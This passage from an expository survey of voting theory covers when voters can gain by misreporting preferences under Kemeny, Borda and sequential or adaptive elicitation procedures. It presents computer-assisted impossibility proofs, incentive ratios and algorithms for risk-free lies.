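| 3 | d≻b≻a≻c | 6 | c≻a≻d≻b | 9 | a≻b≻c≻d |

Voter 3 will falsely say that she prefers c to a. This changes one of the six majorities:

| | Honest answers | After voter 3's misreport |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| a against c | 5–4 | 4–5 |
| a against d | 5–4 | 5–4 |
| b against c | 4–5 | 4–5 |
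| b against d | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| c against d | 4–5 | 4–5 |

When everyone is honest, the majorities fit the ranking a≻d≻c≻b except that a majority prefers b to a. This creates a cycle, so majority-consistency alone does not determine the output. Lederer therefore considers what would happen if voter 1 said that she prefers a to b. The majorities would then form a≻d≻c≻b, and the rule would have to output that ranking, which is at distance 4 from her own, c≻d≻b≻a. Under a strategyproof rule she must do at least as well by being honest, so the honest output can be at most 4 away from her ranking.

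Voters 2, 3 and 4 could reverse the same majority, so the output's distance from their rankings can be at most 3, 3 and 4, respectively. Voter 5 could obtain d≻b≻a≻c by a different misreport, so her limit is 3. Of the 24 possible rankings, only a≻d≻c≻b meets all five limits, so any rule of the kind Lederer is looking for must output it.

After voter 3's misreport, all the majorities fit d≻c≻b≻a except the one for a over d, and the same kind of argument shows that the rule must output d≻c≻b≻a. This ranking is at distance 2 from voter 3's true ranking, while the output when she reports honestly is at distance 3. She gains by lying, so the rule cannot be strategyproof.

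She loses the pair she lied about, a over c, but gets d and b above a. The Kemeny rule produces these two outputs because each overrides only a single 5–4 majority. Her false answer moves a from first place to last, but brings the result only one pair closer to her own ranking. The group loses little by the Kemeny rule's measure, since the total distance to the nine true rankings rises from 24 to 25.

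The proof extends to any larger odd number of voters, because adding two voters with opposite rankings leaves every majority's lead unchanged. Doubling all the voters extends it to even numbers from 18 up. Lederer also used a computer to establish the result for four options and any number of voters from three up. With five or more options, he has no proof for fewer than nine voters or for 10, 12, 14 or 16.

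### The main theorem and its computer proof

Many rules, including Borda, are not majority-consistent. Lederer's main theorem covers nearly all of them because it requires only two modest properties, anonymity and unanimity. A rule is anonymous if its output does not depend on which voter cast which ballot, and unanimous if it places x above y whenever every voter prefers x to y. The theorem states that no anonymous and unanimous rule is Kemeny-strategyproof if there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four.

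Lederer proved this with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of true and false values for a set of variables can satisfy a list of logical conditions. Two voters and five options allow 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations of ballots, and a rule assigns an output to each. Each variable stands for a statement such as "for these ballots, the output is this ranking". The conditions require exactly one output for each combination and forbid any two outputs that would let a voter gain by switching from her true ballot to another. Lederer ensured anonymity by treating combinations as identical if they differ only in who cast which ballot, and unanimity by leaving out every output that contradicts a unanimous preference.

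This produced 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 conditions. The solver showed in less than a minute that no choice of values satisfies all the conditions, so no such rule exists for two voters and five options. A second run gave the same result for four voters and four options.

The solver has shown that no suitable rule exists for two voters and five options, and it follows that none exists for six. Suppose one did. For any two ballots on five options, the centre could add a sixth option at the bottom of both, apply the rule and delete the sixth option from the output. Unanimity would keep that option in last place, so deleting it would not change any voter's distance from the result. The centre would then have a suitable rule for five options, which contradicts the solver's result.

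Similarly, a suitable rule for four voters would give one for two voters if the centre counted each ballot twice. If a voter could gain by changing both copies of her ballot, and she changed them one at a time, at least one of the two changes would bring a gain. Repeating ballots in this way extends the two-voter result to every even number of voters and the four-voter result to every multiple of four.

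The solver's work is too long to check comfortably by reading. Lederer searched for a smaller set of ballot combinations that still leads to a contradiction, and the smallest he found has about 200. The written argument for that set fills more than 20 pages and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. The case of four voters and four options involves thousands of combinations, too many to write out.

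Manuel Eberl and Lederer therefore verified the theorem with Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if each step follows from a small set of logical rules. They used Isabelle to derive the solver's conditions from the definitions of anonymity, unanimity and strategyproofness, then imported the solver's proof for checking. A sceptical reader only needs to check that the formal definitions match the intended ones.

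### What the theorem leaves out

Both anonymity and unanimity are necessary. Dictatorships and semi-dictator rules are unanimous and Kemeny-strategyproof but not anonymous. A rule that always outputs the same ranking is anonymous and Kemeny-strategyproof but ignores unanimous preferences.

Suitable rules do exist for some of the missing numbers of voters. With four options, Athanasoglou and colleagues used a computer to find one for two voters, and Lederer used a solver to show that they exist for three and five. These rules may not be attractive. For example, the two-voter rule singles out one option in advance and always places it as low as unanimity permits. A hiring committee could not defend that to the applicant concerned.

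With four options, the theorem does not settle what happens when the number of voters is even but not a multiple of four (6, 10, 14 and so on), or odd and at least seven. With five or more options, it does not settle any odd number of voters from three up. Lederer can cover these last cases only by strengthening unanimity, so that x must be above y whenever all voters but one prefer x. This condition is no use when there are at least as many options as voters, because all but one of the voters can then support each step of a cycle, and no rule could meet the condition even if everyone were honest. For larger groups, most ordinary rules do meet it, so an odd-sized committee has little reason to expect a familiar rule to be safe.

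One anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof procedure is for the centre to draw a voter at random and adopt her ranking, but the result may reflect the views of a single eccentric voter.

A different assumption about what voters want might also allow an attractive strategyproof rule. Lederer considers a family of measures that give different weights to different positions in the output. His theorem applies if all positions count equally, which is equivalent to using Kemeny distance, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies if only the top position counts. It is not known whether any weighting between these extremes permits an attractive strategyproof rule. The prospects seem poor if voters differ in how they compare rankings. Athanasoglou and colleagues cite a result by Bonkoungou that, among rules that treat all options alike, only dictatorships are strategyproof when voters' preferences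 over outputs can take any form that respects betweenness.

### How much can one voter gain?

A rule that fails the test might still leave voters with little to gain. Lederer measures the possible gain with the incentive ratio, which is based on the number of pairs on which a voter and the output agree. The ratio is the largest factor by which any voter, in an electorate of any size, can multiply that number by misreporting. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof, and the ratio is unbounded if a voter who agrees with the output on no pairs can gain by misreporting.

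The ratio is unbounded for every positional scoring rule, meaning any rule that awards points by position, as Borda does. Suppose 120 voters cast each possible ranking of five options once. All options tie, and the tie-break produces e≻d≻c≻b≻a. The voter who holds a≻b≻c≻d≻e disagrees with this on all ten pairs. If she falsely says that she prefers b and c to a, then under Borda b and c each gain a point and a loses two. The output becomes c≻b≻e≻d≻a, which agrees with her true ranking on four pairs.

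Under the Kemeny rule, a voter who disagrees with the output on every pair cannot gain by lying. This guarantee is useful because such a voter has nothing to lose by trying. But a voter who agrees on just one pair can sometimes gain a great deal. In Lederer's construction for five options, the honest output is a≻b≻c≻d≻e and one voter holds e≻d≻c≻a≻b, so the two agree only on a over b. When she votes honestly, d≻b≻e≻a≻c ties with the honest output and loses on the tie-break. If she swaps her last two choices and reports b over a, d≻b≻e≻a≻c wins. She agrees with that ranking on five pairs, compared with one in the honest output.

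| Rule | Incentive ratio with m options | Five options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda and other positional scoring rules | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| Kemeny | from m(m − 1)/2 − m to m(m − 1)/2 | 5 to 10 | 35 to 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | m − 2 | 3 | 8 |

These figures hold for four or more options. The exact ratio for Kemeny is unknown, but with five options it is at most 6 if ties are absent either before or after the lie. Squaring the distances before adding them raises the ratio to exactly 10.

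The Minimal Compromise rule orders the options by the worst position that any voter gives them. Lederer proves that its ratio is the lowest possible among unanimous rules that score each option only by how many voters put it in each position. It is still easy to manipulate. On the hiring committee, where two voters hold a≻b≻c≻d and voter 3 holds b≻a≻c≻d, the worst position of both a and b is second. If ties are broken alphabetically, a comes first, but voter 3 can falsely say that she prefers c to a. This lowers a's worst position to third, and the output becomes her own ranking, b≻a≻c≻d.

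The rule has a low ratio, but it also lets one voter give an option the lowest possible score by ranking it last, however everyone else ranks it. In a large electorate, every option will probably be somebody's last choice, in which case all options tie and the tie-break determines the whole ranking. No voter can then gain by lying, but only because the votes no longer affect the ranking.

A low incentive ratio limits how much any voter can gain by lying, whatever the electorate. Lederer suggests that this may be enough to deter lying, because a voter has to put effort into learning the others' rankings and working out a successful lie. A high ratio is much weaker evidence that lying will be a problem in practice. It may come from a single electorate in which two very different rankings tie, and it does not show how often voters get such an opportunity or whether they would recognise it. The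 ratio also depends heavily on how many pairs the final ranking orders the same way as the voter's own ranking when she reports honestly. Going from zero such pairs to one counts as an unbounded gain, while going from five to ten counts only as a doubling.

In each of the examples above with five, seven and nine voters, the liar's agreement with the Kemeny ranking rises by exactly a third. That is far below the worst case, even though these examples were chosen to show that lying can work. Lying can also backfire, depending on how ties are broken. In a different five-voter example from Lederer, a voter's one false answer leaves three rankings tied under the Kemeny rule. The tie-break selects the one at distance 3 from her own ranking, which is closer than the honest result at distance 4. The other two are at distance 5, so she would have been better off telling the truth if the tie-break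 had selected either of them.

Small committees that rank many options can do better than the table suggests. Lederer points to Proportional Sequential Borda, a rule that guarantees each of n voters agreement with the final ranking on at least 1/n of all pairs, rounded down. With three members and ten applicants, each member who answers honestly agrees with the final ranking on at least 15 of the 45 pairs. Lying could therefore at most triple her agreement, while the general bound for the Minimal Compromise rule allows a factor of up to 8.

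## Does asking one question at a time create new reasons to lie?

A voter who wants to lie successfully usually has to find out how the others will vote, and the effort may deter her. But when the centre asks its queries one at a time, it can give her some of this information without her having to look for it. In adaptive elicitation, the centre chooses each query based on the answers it already has, so a voter who knows this can infer something about those answers from the query she receives. She can also infer that the result is still open, because the centre is still asking.

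Whether a voter can gain by lying may depend on when the pair of options is chosen. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) describes a committee whose members each submit a ranking while the chair, at the same moment, picks two options. The option that more members rank higher wins. No member can influence which pair the chair picks, so honesty is best, as in any majority vote between two options. If the chair instead reads the rankings before picking the pair, a member's ranking can affect which two options are compared, and she may gain by misreporting it.

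### Procedures as trees

In *Vote Elicitation*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) represent a procedure for asking queries as a tree. Each branching point specifies a voter and a query, and has one branch for each answer she could give, so a pairwise query has two. The centre starts at the top and follows the branch for each answer it receives until there are no more branches, when the answers must be enough to determine the winner. As before, the centre skips any query whose answer it can infer.

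In coarse elicitation, the centre asks each voter it approaches for her whole ballot, while in fine elicitation it may ask for only part of the ballot, such as a single comparison. Both save effort because the centre can stop once it knows the winner. If everyone is honest, the winner is the same as if the centre had collected all the ballots at the start. Any new reason to lie must therefore come from what voters learn while the centre is collecting votes.

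Almost every voting rule fails strategyproofness even when everyone votes at once, so that standard is too strict to show whether asking one question at a time creates new reasons to lie. Conitzer and Sandholm use a weaker standard, Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Voters do not know each other's preferences, but they agree on how likely each possibility is. Honesty is an equilibrium if no voter can raise her expected value by answering differently while the others answer honestly.

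### What a voter learns from her place in the queue

Even when the centre asks for whole ballots, knowing how many others have already voted may give a voter a reason to lie. Conitzer and Sandholm show this with approval voting, in which voters approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. A lottery breaks ties. An honest voter approves every option she values at 1/2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

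There are three voters. Voter 1 approves either only a or only c, with equal probability. Voter 2 approves either only c or both b and c, again with equal probability. Voter 3 values a at 1, b at 1/4 and c at 0, so her honest ballot approves only a. Whether she also approves b matters only if voter 2 has approved b and c. In that case, her ballot has these values for her:

| Voter 3's ballot | Voter 1 approves a | Voter 1 approves c | Average |
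|---|---|---|---|
| Only a (honest) | a wins: 1 | c wins: 0 | 1/2 |
| a and b | a and b tie: 5/8 | b and c tie: 1/8 | 3/8 |

If everyone votes at once, voter 3 does better by being honest. Suppose instead that the centre asks voter 1 first. If voter 1 approves a, the centre asks voter 3 next, and her honest ballot decides the election. If voter 1 approves c, the centre asks voter 2 next, and stops if voter 2 approves only c. The centre has a good reason to use this procedure, because no other finishes sooner on average.

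But the centre now reaches voter 3 last only if voter 1 approved c and voter 2 approved b and c. If she knows that two people have already voted, she can infer that honesty will get her nothing, while falsely approving b is worth 1/8. The lie harms voter 1, who values c at 1 and b at 0. Conitzer and Sandholm object to such lies because they can lead to a worse winner and give an unfair advantage to people the centre asks late.

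### What a voter learns from the query itself

If the centre asks for only part of a ballot at a time, a voter may learn just as much from what she is asked, even if she knows nothing about the queue. Another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples has two voters. Voter 1 approves either b and c or a and b, with equal probability, and values the options she approves at 1 and the other at 0. Voter 2 values a at 1, b at 3/4 and c at 0, so her honest ballot approves a and b.

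| Voter 2's ballot | Voter 1 approves b and c | Voter 1 approves a and b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (honest) | b wins: 3/4 | a and b tie: 7/8 | 13/16 |
| Only a | all three tie: 7/12 | a wins: 1 | 19/24 |

If both vote at once, honesty is slightly better for voter 2, since 13/16 is about 0.81 and 19/24 about 0.79.

Now the centre asks about one option at a time, again in an order that needs the fewest queries on average. It first asks voter 1 whether she approves a. If she says no, it asks her about b, then asks voter 2 about b and c. By then b has two approvals and neither rival can get more than one, so the centre stops after four queries. If voter 1 says yes to a, the centre asks voter 2 about a next and needs five queries in total.

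Voter 2 can therefore tell from her first query which ballot voter 1 holds. If the query is about b, honesty is still best for her. If it is about a, she knows an honest ballot is worth 7/8 and a lie is worth 1, so she will say she does not approve b. This lie harms nobody, because voter 1 likes a and b equally.

### The same problem with pairwise queries

These examples use approval queries, which ask about one option, rather than pairwise queries. Conitzer and Sandholm chose approval voting because it is very simple, and they state that similar problems arise under any reasonable rule. The argument requires only that a voter's best answer depend on the others' preferences and that the centre's choice of query reveal something about those preferences. Pairwise queries can easily meet both conditions.

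Suppose three voters use the Borda rule, and a lottery breaks ties. Voter 1 holds a≻b≻c. Voter 2 is equally likely to hold a≻b≻c or c≻a≻b. Voter 3 holds b≻a≻c and values b at 10, a at 8 and c at 0. She is considering lying about a and c by reporting b≻c≻a.

| Voter 2's ranking | Scores of a, b, c if voter 3 is honest | Scores after her misreport | Value to her: honest | Value to her: misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
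| a≻b≻c | 5, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 1 | 8 | 9 |
| c≻a≻b | 4, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | | | 8 | 7.5 |

If everyone votes at once, voter 3 is honest and neither of the others can gain by lying. The centre might instead question voters 1 and 2 first, then ask voter 3 to compare the two current leaders. This is a natural shortcut because, as Conitzer and Sandholm prove, finding the smallest set of ballots that settles a Borda election is computationally hard, even for a centre that knows every ballot in advance.

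If voter 2 holds a≻b≻c, the leaders are a and b. If voter 2 holds c≻a≻b, the leaders are a and c. So when the centre begins by asking voter 3 about a and b, she knows that voter 2 holds a≻b≻c, as in the first row of the table. She truthfully says that she prefers b to a, but when the centre asks about a and c, she falsely says that she prefers c. The lie gives b an even chance of winning and raises her expected value from 8 to 9.

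### Hiding what the queries reveal

The remedy is for the centre to choose each voter's next question using only her own earlier answers. Conitzer and Sandholm call such a policy nondivulging. The centre may still use other people's answers to decide whether to ask her anything more, but not what to ask.

They prove that a nondivulging policy has the same equilibria as ordinary voting if a voter learns nothing beyond her queries and their order. She can work out in advance which query would follow each of her answers, so she can plan all her answers before the centre asks anything. Every such plan amounts to one ordinary ballot, so each voter has the same choices as in ordinary voting, and they lead to the same results.

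She still learns from each query that the result is open, but this gives her no new reason to lie. It only rules out cases where the centre would already have stopped, and her answer would have made no difference in those cases.

The remedy requires no extra queries in the examples above. In the Borda example, the centre can always begin by asking voter 3 to compare a and c. If she honestly answers a, then a wins whichever ranking voter 2 holds. That takes one query, while asking about the leaders sometimes takes two. In the two-voter approval example, the centre can always ask voter 2 about b, then c, then a if necessary. It still needs four queries in one case and five in the other.

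In other elections, a nondivulging policy can require many more queries. Suppose ten applicants compete under Borda and only one voter remains, with two applicants tied for the lead and the others at least ten points behind. An adaptive centre needs only one query, because whichever leader the last voter prefers will win. Under a nondivulging policy, the centre must follow a sequence that does not depend on who is leading. If it uses a standard sorting method, it may need as many as 25 queries to reach the comparison between the two leaders.

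The last voter in this example would have no reason to lie even if she knew the scores, since only two applicants can still win. The centre might therefore want to ask about those two directly in such cases, instead of sending the usual query. But then any voter who received the usual query would learn that more than two applicants could still win. She could rule out the cases in which honesty is clearly best, so lying would become more attractive to her.

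Nondivulging policies only restore the equilibria of ordinary voting, so if honesty was not an equilibrium there, it will not be one here. The centre must also conceal everything except the queries themselves. Conitzer and Sandholm doubt that it can fully hide how many people have already voted, because a voter at least knows what time her query arrives.

### Majority votes in sequence

Committees and parliaments often hold a series of majority votes in which everyone compares the same two options and the loser drops out. In the amendment procedure, the options come up in a fixed order called an agenda, and the winner of each round faces the next option. The parliaments of Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom use it, as does the US Congress, according to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015). Under this procedure, a voter's answer also helps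 decide which two options are compared next.

Suppose voter 1 holds a≻b≻c, voter 2 holds b≻c≻a and voter 3 holds c≻a≻b. The first vote is between a and b, and the winner then faces c. If everyone is honest, a beats b by 2 to 1 and then loses to c by 2 to 1, so voter 1 gets her last choice. If she lies and votes for b in the first round, b beats a and then c, so she gets her second choice.

She can find this lie by backward induction, working back from the last round. In that round only two options remain, so everyone votes honestly. Option a would lose to c, while b would beat c. So although the first ballot names a and b, the voters are choosing between c and b. Voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, so both vote for b. Voter 3 prefers c, so she votes for a. Kleiner and Moldovanu, in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, credit Robin Farquharson's 1969 work with the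 first analysis of such sequences as games. Researchers call voters who look ahead this way sophisticated.

The order of the votes matters whether or not these three voters look ahead:

| First round | Second round | Winner if all are honest | Winner if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | winner against c | c | b |
| b against c | winner against a | a | c |
| c against a | winner against b | b | a |

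If the centre had collected complete rankings and worked out both rounds itself, voter 1 could have obtained the same result by reporting b≻a≻c, so taking the votes one at a time did not create her reason to lie. But the format does make the lie easier to plan, because she can wait until the second round to decide how to vote in it.

A chair who chooses the agenda as the votes come in has a further advantage. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies such a chair facing sophisticated voters. In one case, a majority prefers z to x but approves x because the voters foresee that rejecting it would lead to y.

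In the three-voter example, the majorities form a cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner and the voters know each other's preferences, sophisticated voting always elects it, whatever the agenda. Kleiner and Moldovanu attribute this result to Nicholas Miller and point out that honest voting may still not be an equilibrium. Suppose the rankings are a≻b≻c, b≻c≻a and c≻b≻a, so that b is the Condorcet winner, and the first vote is again between a and b. If the others vote honestly, the supporter of c can make c win by first voting for a, her last choice. Then a beats b, and c beats a in the second vote.

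The supporter of a can prevent this by voting for b in the first round, but only if she anticipates it. When voters are unsure of each other's preferences, the lie can be part of an equilibrium, as long as supporters of c do not value b too highly. In that equilibrium, the Condorcet winner loses whenever each option is one voter's favourite.

A different agenda removes the problem if preferences are single-peaked on a line known in advance, here a–b–c. The centre first holds a vote between the two extremes, a and c, and the winner then faces b. Supporters of a and c want their own side to win the first round. A supporter of b affects the first round only if the other two voters split between a and c. In that case b wins the second round whichever extreme she backed, because the supporter of the losing extreme also votes for b. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium whatever the voters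 believe about each other and whatever the centre reveals between rounds.

Some legislatures follow a similar principle. Germany's Bundesrat votes first on the proposal furthest from the status quo. Kleiner and Moldovanu suggest that this helps explain why systematic studies have found little strategic voting in legislatures, since under such agendas a sophisticated voter votes exactly as an honest one would. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the US Congress the status quo always enters in the last round, even when it is an extreme option. Party discipline and the need to explain votes to constituents may also lead legislators to vote honestly.

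In experiments with real voting data, Bredereck and colleagues found that a coalition needed, on average, more than half the voters to make a chosen option win. But a legislator who only wants a somewhat better result may need far fewer allies.

Sophisticated voting can also produce very bad results when a group decides several connected issues in turn. In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang consider a series of yes-or-no decisions by voters who know each other's preferences. Ten decisions have 1,024 possible combined outcomes. With 201 or more voters, some sets of preferences lead sophisticated voters to an outcome that every voter likes less than each of 969 others. Xia, Conitzer and Lang constructed this as a worst case, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

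### Is it easy to see that honesty is best?

Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, a voter may not realise it. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) proposes a test for whether she can recognise it easily. At each point where she might depart from honesty, she compares the worst result that could follow if she stays honest with the best that could follow if she doesn't. If the worst honest result is always at least as good, honesty is obviously dominant, and she doesn't need to work through what the others might do case by case. A procedure is obviously strategyproof if honesty is obviously dominant for every participant.

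Asking people in turn can help a procedure pass this test. In one of Li's experiments, groups of four people divided four cash prizes. In some groups, each person ranked the prizes, and a computer then gave each person, in a random order of priority, their highest-ranked prize still available. In other groups, people took turns choosing.

Honesty is a dominant strategy whether people submit rankings or choose in turn, but it is obvious only when they choose in turn. An honest ranking may get a person her third choice, while a ranking that puts her second choice first may get her that second choice. When she chooses in turn, she can see what is left and take the best. With rankings, 36% of games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with 7% when people chose in turn. In a single round with prizes twelve times as large, the figures were 40% and 8%. The most common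 mistake in the rankings was to swap the two best prizes.

So revealing earlier choices can also make people more honest. In Li's experiment, each person controls her own prize once her turn comes, whereas a voter still depends on people who have not yet answered. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016) point out in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* that this is why even a majority vote between two options fails the test. If three or more people vote in turn, the first voter may vote honestly and lose because everyone else votes against her, or she may lie and still get the option she prefers because everyone else votes for it. Her worst result from voting honestly is therefore worse than her best result from lying, even though the lie would not have caused the better result.

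Among rules that choose between two options by requiring a majority of a set size, only unanimity passes this test. For example, if a committee hires an applicant only when every member agrees, a member who opposes the applicant can block the appointment immediately, and a member who supports the applicant gains nothing by blocking it.

The test seems too strict here, since most people can probably understand why honesty is safe in a majority vote between two options. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (2024) proposes a weaker version of the test and describes families of two-option, majority-type rules that satisfy it.

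In other respects the test is too lenient, because it doesn't account for how hard it can be to find the best strategy. Li gives the example of a chess position from which White can force a win. The winning strategy is obviously dominant, since even its worst result is a win, yet strong players often miss it. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan have therefore proposed stricter tests that limit how far ahead a person must plan. Under one of them, she needs to foresee only her next decision.

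Limited foresight also restricts what voters can gain by lying. Voter 1 had to look only one round ahead to see that she should vote for b. With ten options, the amendment procedure has nine rounds, and a voter who looks only one round ahead can miss a lie that helps her several rounds later.

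## How can a voter lie without contradicting herself?

A voter who submits a whole ballot has to invent only one false ranking. If the centre asks for comparisons one at a time, she has to reveal that ranking in pieces, often before she knows which lie will be useful, and she can't take an answer back. Naamani-Dery and colleagues work out which lies she can still tell. Their model, published in 2015 and expanded in 2019, uses the Borda rule.

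### What the voter knows in each round

At the start of each round, the centre works out the possible winners, which are the options that would win under at least one way of completing the voters' rankings that fits all the answers so far. The centre then picks one voter and one pair of options, tells her the list of possible winners, and records her answer with everything that follows from it by transitivity. The centre stops when one option is a necessary winner, meaning that it wins however the voters complete their rankings. Ties go to the alphabetically earlier option.

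Answers are binding and the centre never asks what it can already infer, so every query settles at least one new pair and the process must end. *Iterative voting with partial preferences* (2024) finds, however, that when voters can revise their reports, they may keep changing them forever.

The earlier hiring committee example shows what the list can reveal. Voters 1 and 2 hold a≻b≻c≻d and have answered every query. Voter 3 holds b≻a≻c≻d and has so far said only that she prefers b to a. In *Preference Elicitation for Group Decisions Using Voting Theory*, Dery finds the range of each option's Borda score by counting. The minimum is the number of comparisons the option has already won. The maximum is the score for winning every comparison (here 9) minus the number it has already lost.

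| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons already won | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparisons already lost | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Possible Borda score | 6–8 | 5–7 | 2–5 | 0–3 |

Neither c nor d can reach the 6 points that a already has, so only a and b can win. For b to win, voter 3 must rank b first and a last, which would leave b with 7 points and a with 6.

### Why the liar keeps a complete false ranking

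If a voter contradicts herself, the centre could discard her answers or even cancel the election. A liar therefore needs all her answers, true and false, to fit a single ranking.

Naamani-Dery and colleagues assume that the voter keeps a ranking in mind and answers every query from it. It starts as her true ranking, but before any answer she may revise it, as long as the new version agrees with all her earlier answers.

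Naamani-Dery and colleagues also assume that the voter changes her ranking as little as possible, measured by Kemeny distance. Small changes keep her lies from grossly distorting her views and leave her more freedom in later answers. She measures the change from her current ranking, not her true one, because she can't undo the lies she has already told. The researchers do not prove that small changes serve her best in the long run.

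### Which false rankings carry no risk

The voter in this model lies only if doing so doesn't risk a worse winner. She considers a situation possible if it fits the list of possible winners and her own answers. One ranking locally dominates another if it gives her a better winner in at least one of these situations and a worse winner in none.

Under the Borda rule, local dominance depends only on distances within her ranking. If she places x three places above y, she adds three points to x's lead over y. Call this number the gap between x and y, and write it g(x, y) for her current ranking P and g′(x, y) for a new ranking P′. Suppose that P orders the possible winners w₁≻w₂≻…≻wₗ. The central theorem is that P′ locally dominates P exactly when:

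- P′ also orders them w₁≻w₂≻…≻wₗ;
- g′(wₖ, wₖ₊₁) ≥ g(wₖ, wₖ₊₁) for every neighbouring pair;
- g′(wₖ, wₖ₊₁) > g(wₖ, wₖ₊₁) for at least one neighbouring pair.

In words, she must keep the possible winners in order, bring no two neighbours closer together and move at least one pair further apart.

Such a change is harmless. Suppose it makes y win instead of x. Both must be on the list, because the list allows for every answer she could still give. If she liked y less than x, the new ranking would give x at least as large a lead over y as the old one did, so y could not have overtaken x. She must therefore prefer y.

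The conditions are also necessary. If P′ reversed two neighbouring possible winners, her lie would elect the one she likes less whenever the other voters left those two tied and everything else far behind. If P′ narrowed a gap, the other voters might give the lower option a lead that the old gap would overcome but the new one would not. If P′ left every gap the same, the lie would never change the winner.

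Now suppose the centre asks voter 3 to compare a and c. Her current ranking is b≻a≻c≻d, and the closest ranking that supports the answer c≻a is b≻c≻a≻d. This ranking keeps b above a and widens the gap between them from one place to two, so she can say c≻a at no risk.

For all she knows, the lie could even decide the election. Voter 1 might hold a≻c≻b≻d and voter 2 b≻a≻d≻c, which would produce the same list. If she completed her ranking honestly, a and b would tie at 7 points and a would win the alphabetical tie-break. With the false ranking, b would win 7 to 6.

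The list also keeps her from electing c by accident. If voters 1 and 2 had both ranked the candidates a≻c≻b≻d, the centre would have listed a and c as the possible winners, and she would have answered a≻c honestly.

At the start of an election, when every option can still win, the theorem rules out lying because keeping all the options in order means keeping the whole ranking. Similarly, *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) proves that a voter casting a complete ballot under Borda has no risk-free lie if she knows nothing about the others' votes. Opportunities to lie arise only when some options can no longer win, because she can then use them to widen the gaps between the possible winners.

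The list of options that can still win can only get shorter as answers come in. So however often a voter has lied, the options still on it are in the same order in her current ranking as in her true one, and the gaps between them are at least as wide.

### Finding the lie

The more options and recorded answers there are, the harder it is for a voter to see which false ranking to adopt. Suppose the centre asks the voter to compare x and y, and her current ranking has x above y. The 2019 algorithm looks for a ranking that supports the answer y≻x.

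1. Find the stretch of her ranking that runs from the highest possible winner to the lowest, including both. If x and y are both inside it, both above it or both below it, she answers honestly, because the smallest change that swaps them would not lengthen the stretch.
2. Otherwise, cut the ranking at some point between x and y, and place y directly above x at the cut. Other options stay on their own side of the cut, with two exceptions. Any option that she has already called worse than x goes below x, and any option she has called better than y goes above y.
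3. Do this for every possible cut, and measure how far each new ranking is from her current one.
4. If one of the closest rankings meets the theorem's three conditions, she adopts it and answers y≻x. Otherwise she answers honestly.

In their 2015 paper, Naamani-Dery and colleagues give an example with eleven options. With the options renamed, the voter's ranking is x≻P≻e≻Q≻f≻g≻h≻i≻j≻y≻R, where only P, Q and R can still win. She has already said x≻g, x≻i and h≻y, so g and i must stay below x, and h must stay above y. Applying the 2019 steps gives these rankings:

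| Cut just above | New ranking | Distance | Locally dominates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | h≻y≻x≻P≻e≻Q≻f≻g≻i≻j≻R | 14 | no |
| e | P≻h≻y≻x≻e≻Q≻f≻g≻i≻j≻R | 13 | no |
| Q | P≻e≻h≻y≻x≻Q≻f≻g≻i≻j≻R | 12 | no |
| f | P≻e≻Q≻h≻y≻x≻f≻g≻i≻j≻R | 11 | yes |
| g, h, i or j | P≻e≻Q≻f≻h≻y≻x≻g≻i≻j≻R | 10 | yes |
| y | P≻e≻Q≻f≻h≻j≻y≻x≻g≻i≻R | 12 | yes |

The first three fail because they remove h and y from between Q and R, which brings those two possible winners closer together. She adopts the ranking at distance 10 and answers y≻x. Her favourite, x, can no longer win, so she uses it to push R further below Q.

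Earlier answers can also force her to answer honestly. If she had said only x≻e, moving x below Q would force her to move e too, which would bring P and Q closer together. Leaving x above Q would bring Q and R closer together.

The algorithm is fast because it tries at most eleven cuts for eleven options, which have almost 40 million possible rankings. These cuts are enough because Naamani-Dery and colleagues prove that every closest ranking has the form described in step 2. For example, if another option stood between y and x, a swap would bring the ranking closer to her current one. With m options, there are at most m cuts, and measuring each distance takes on the order of m² steps, so the search takes on the order of m³. This is polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of options.

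But the voter first needs the list of possible winners, and compiling it can be much harder. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, prove that deciding whether an option is a possible winner under Borda is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The problem is NP-complete even if each voter has at most four undecided pairs.

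Naamani-Dery and colleagues say the list can be found efficiently, but Xia and Conitzer found a mistake in the proof of one of the papers they cite, by Konczak and Lang (2005). According to *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020), the problem stays NP-complete for several restricted kinds of incomplete ranking, including those that rank some options and leave out the rest.

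This matters less in small elections, since the problem is easy for any fixed number of options. Checking for a necessary winner is always easy under Borda, so the centre can tell when to stop. In large elections, it could use Dery's score ranges to list every option whose maximum score is at least the highest minimum score. The list might include options that can't win. A voter who relied on it would still run no risk, because she would only protect more gaps than necessary, but some of her lies would be pointless.

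A voter who knows more can have a harder problem. Conitzer and colleagues show that under Borda, when a voter sees each of the others' incomplete rankings, it is NP-hard for her even to tell whether a risk-free lie exists. A voter who sees only the list needs to check only the order and the gaps.

### Safe queries and the careful voting centre

A risk-free lie never reverses the order of two possible winners, so the centre gets a true answer whenever it asks a voter to compare two of them, even if she has lied before. Naamani-Dery and colleagues call such a question a safe query. A careful voting centre asks only safe queries as long as any remain.

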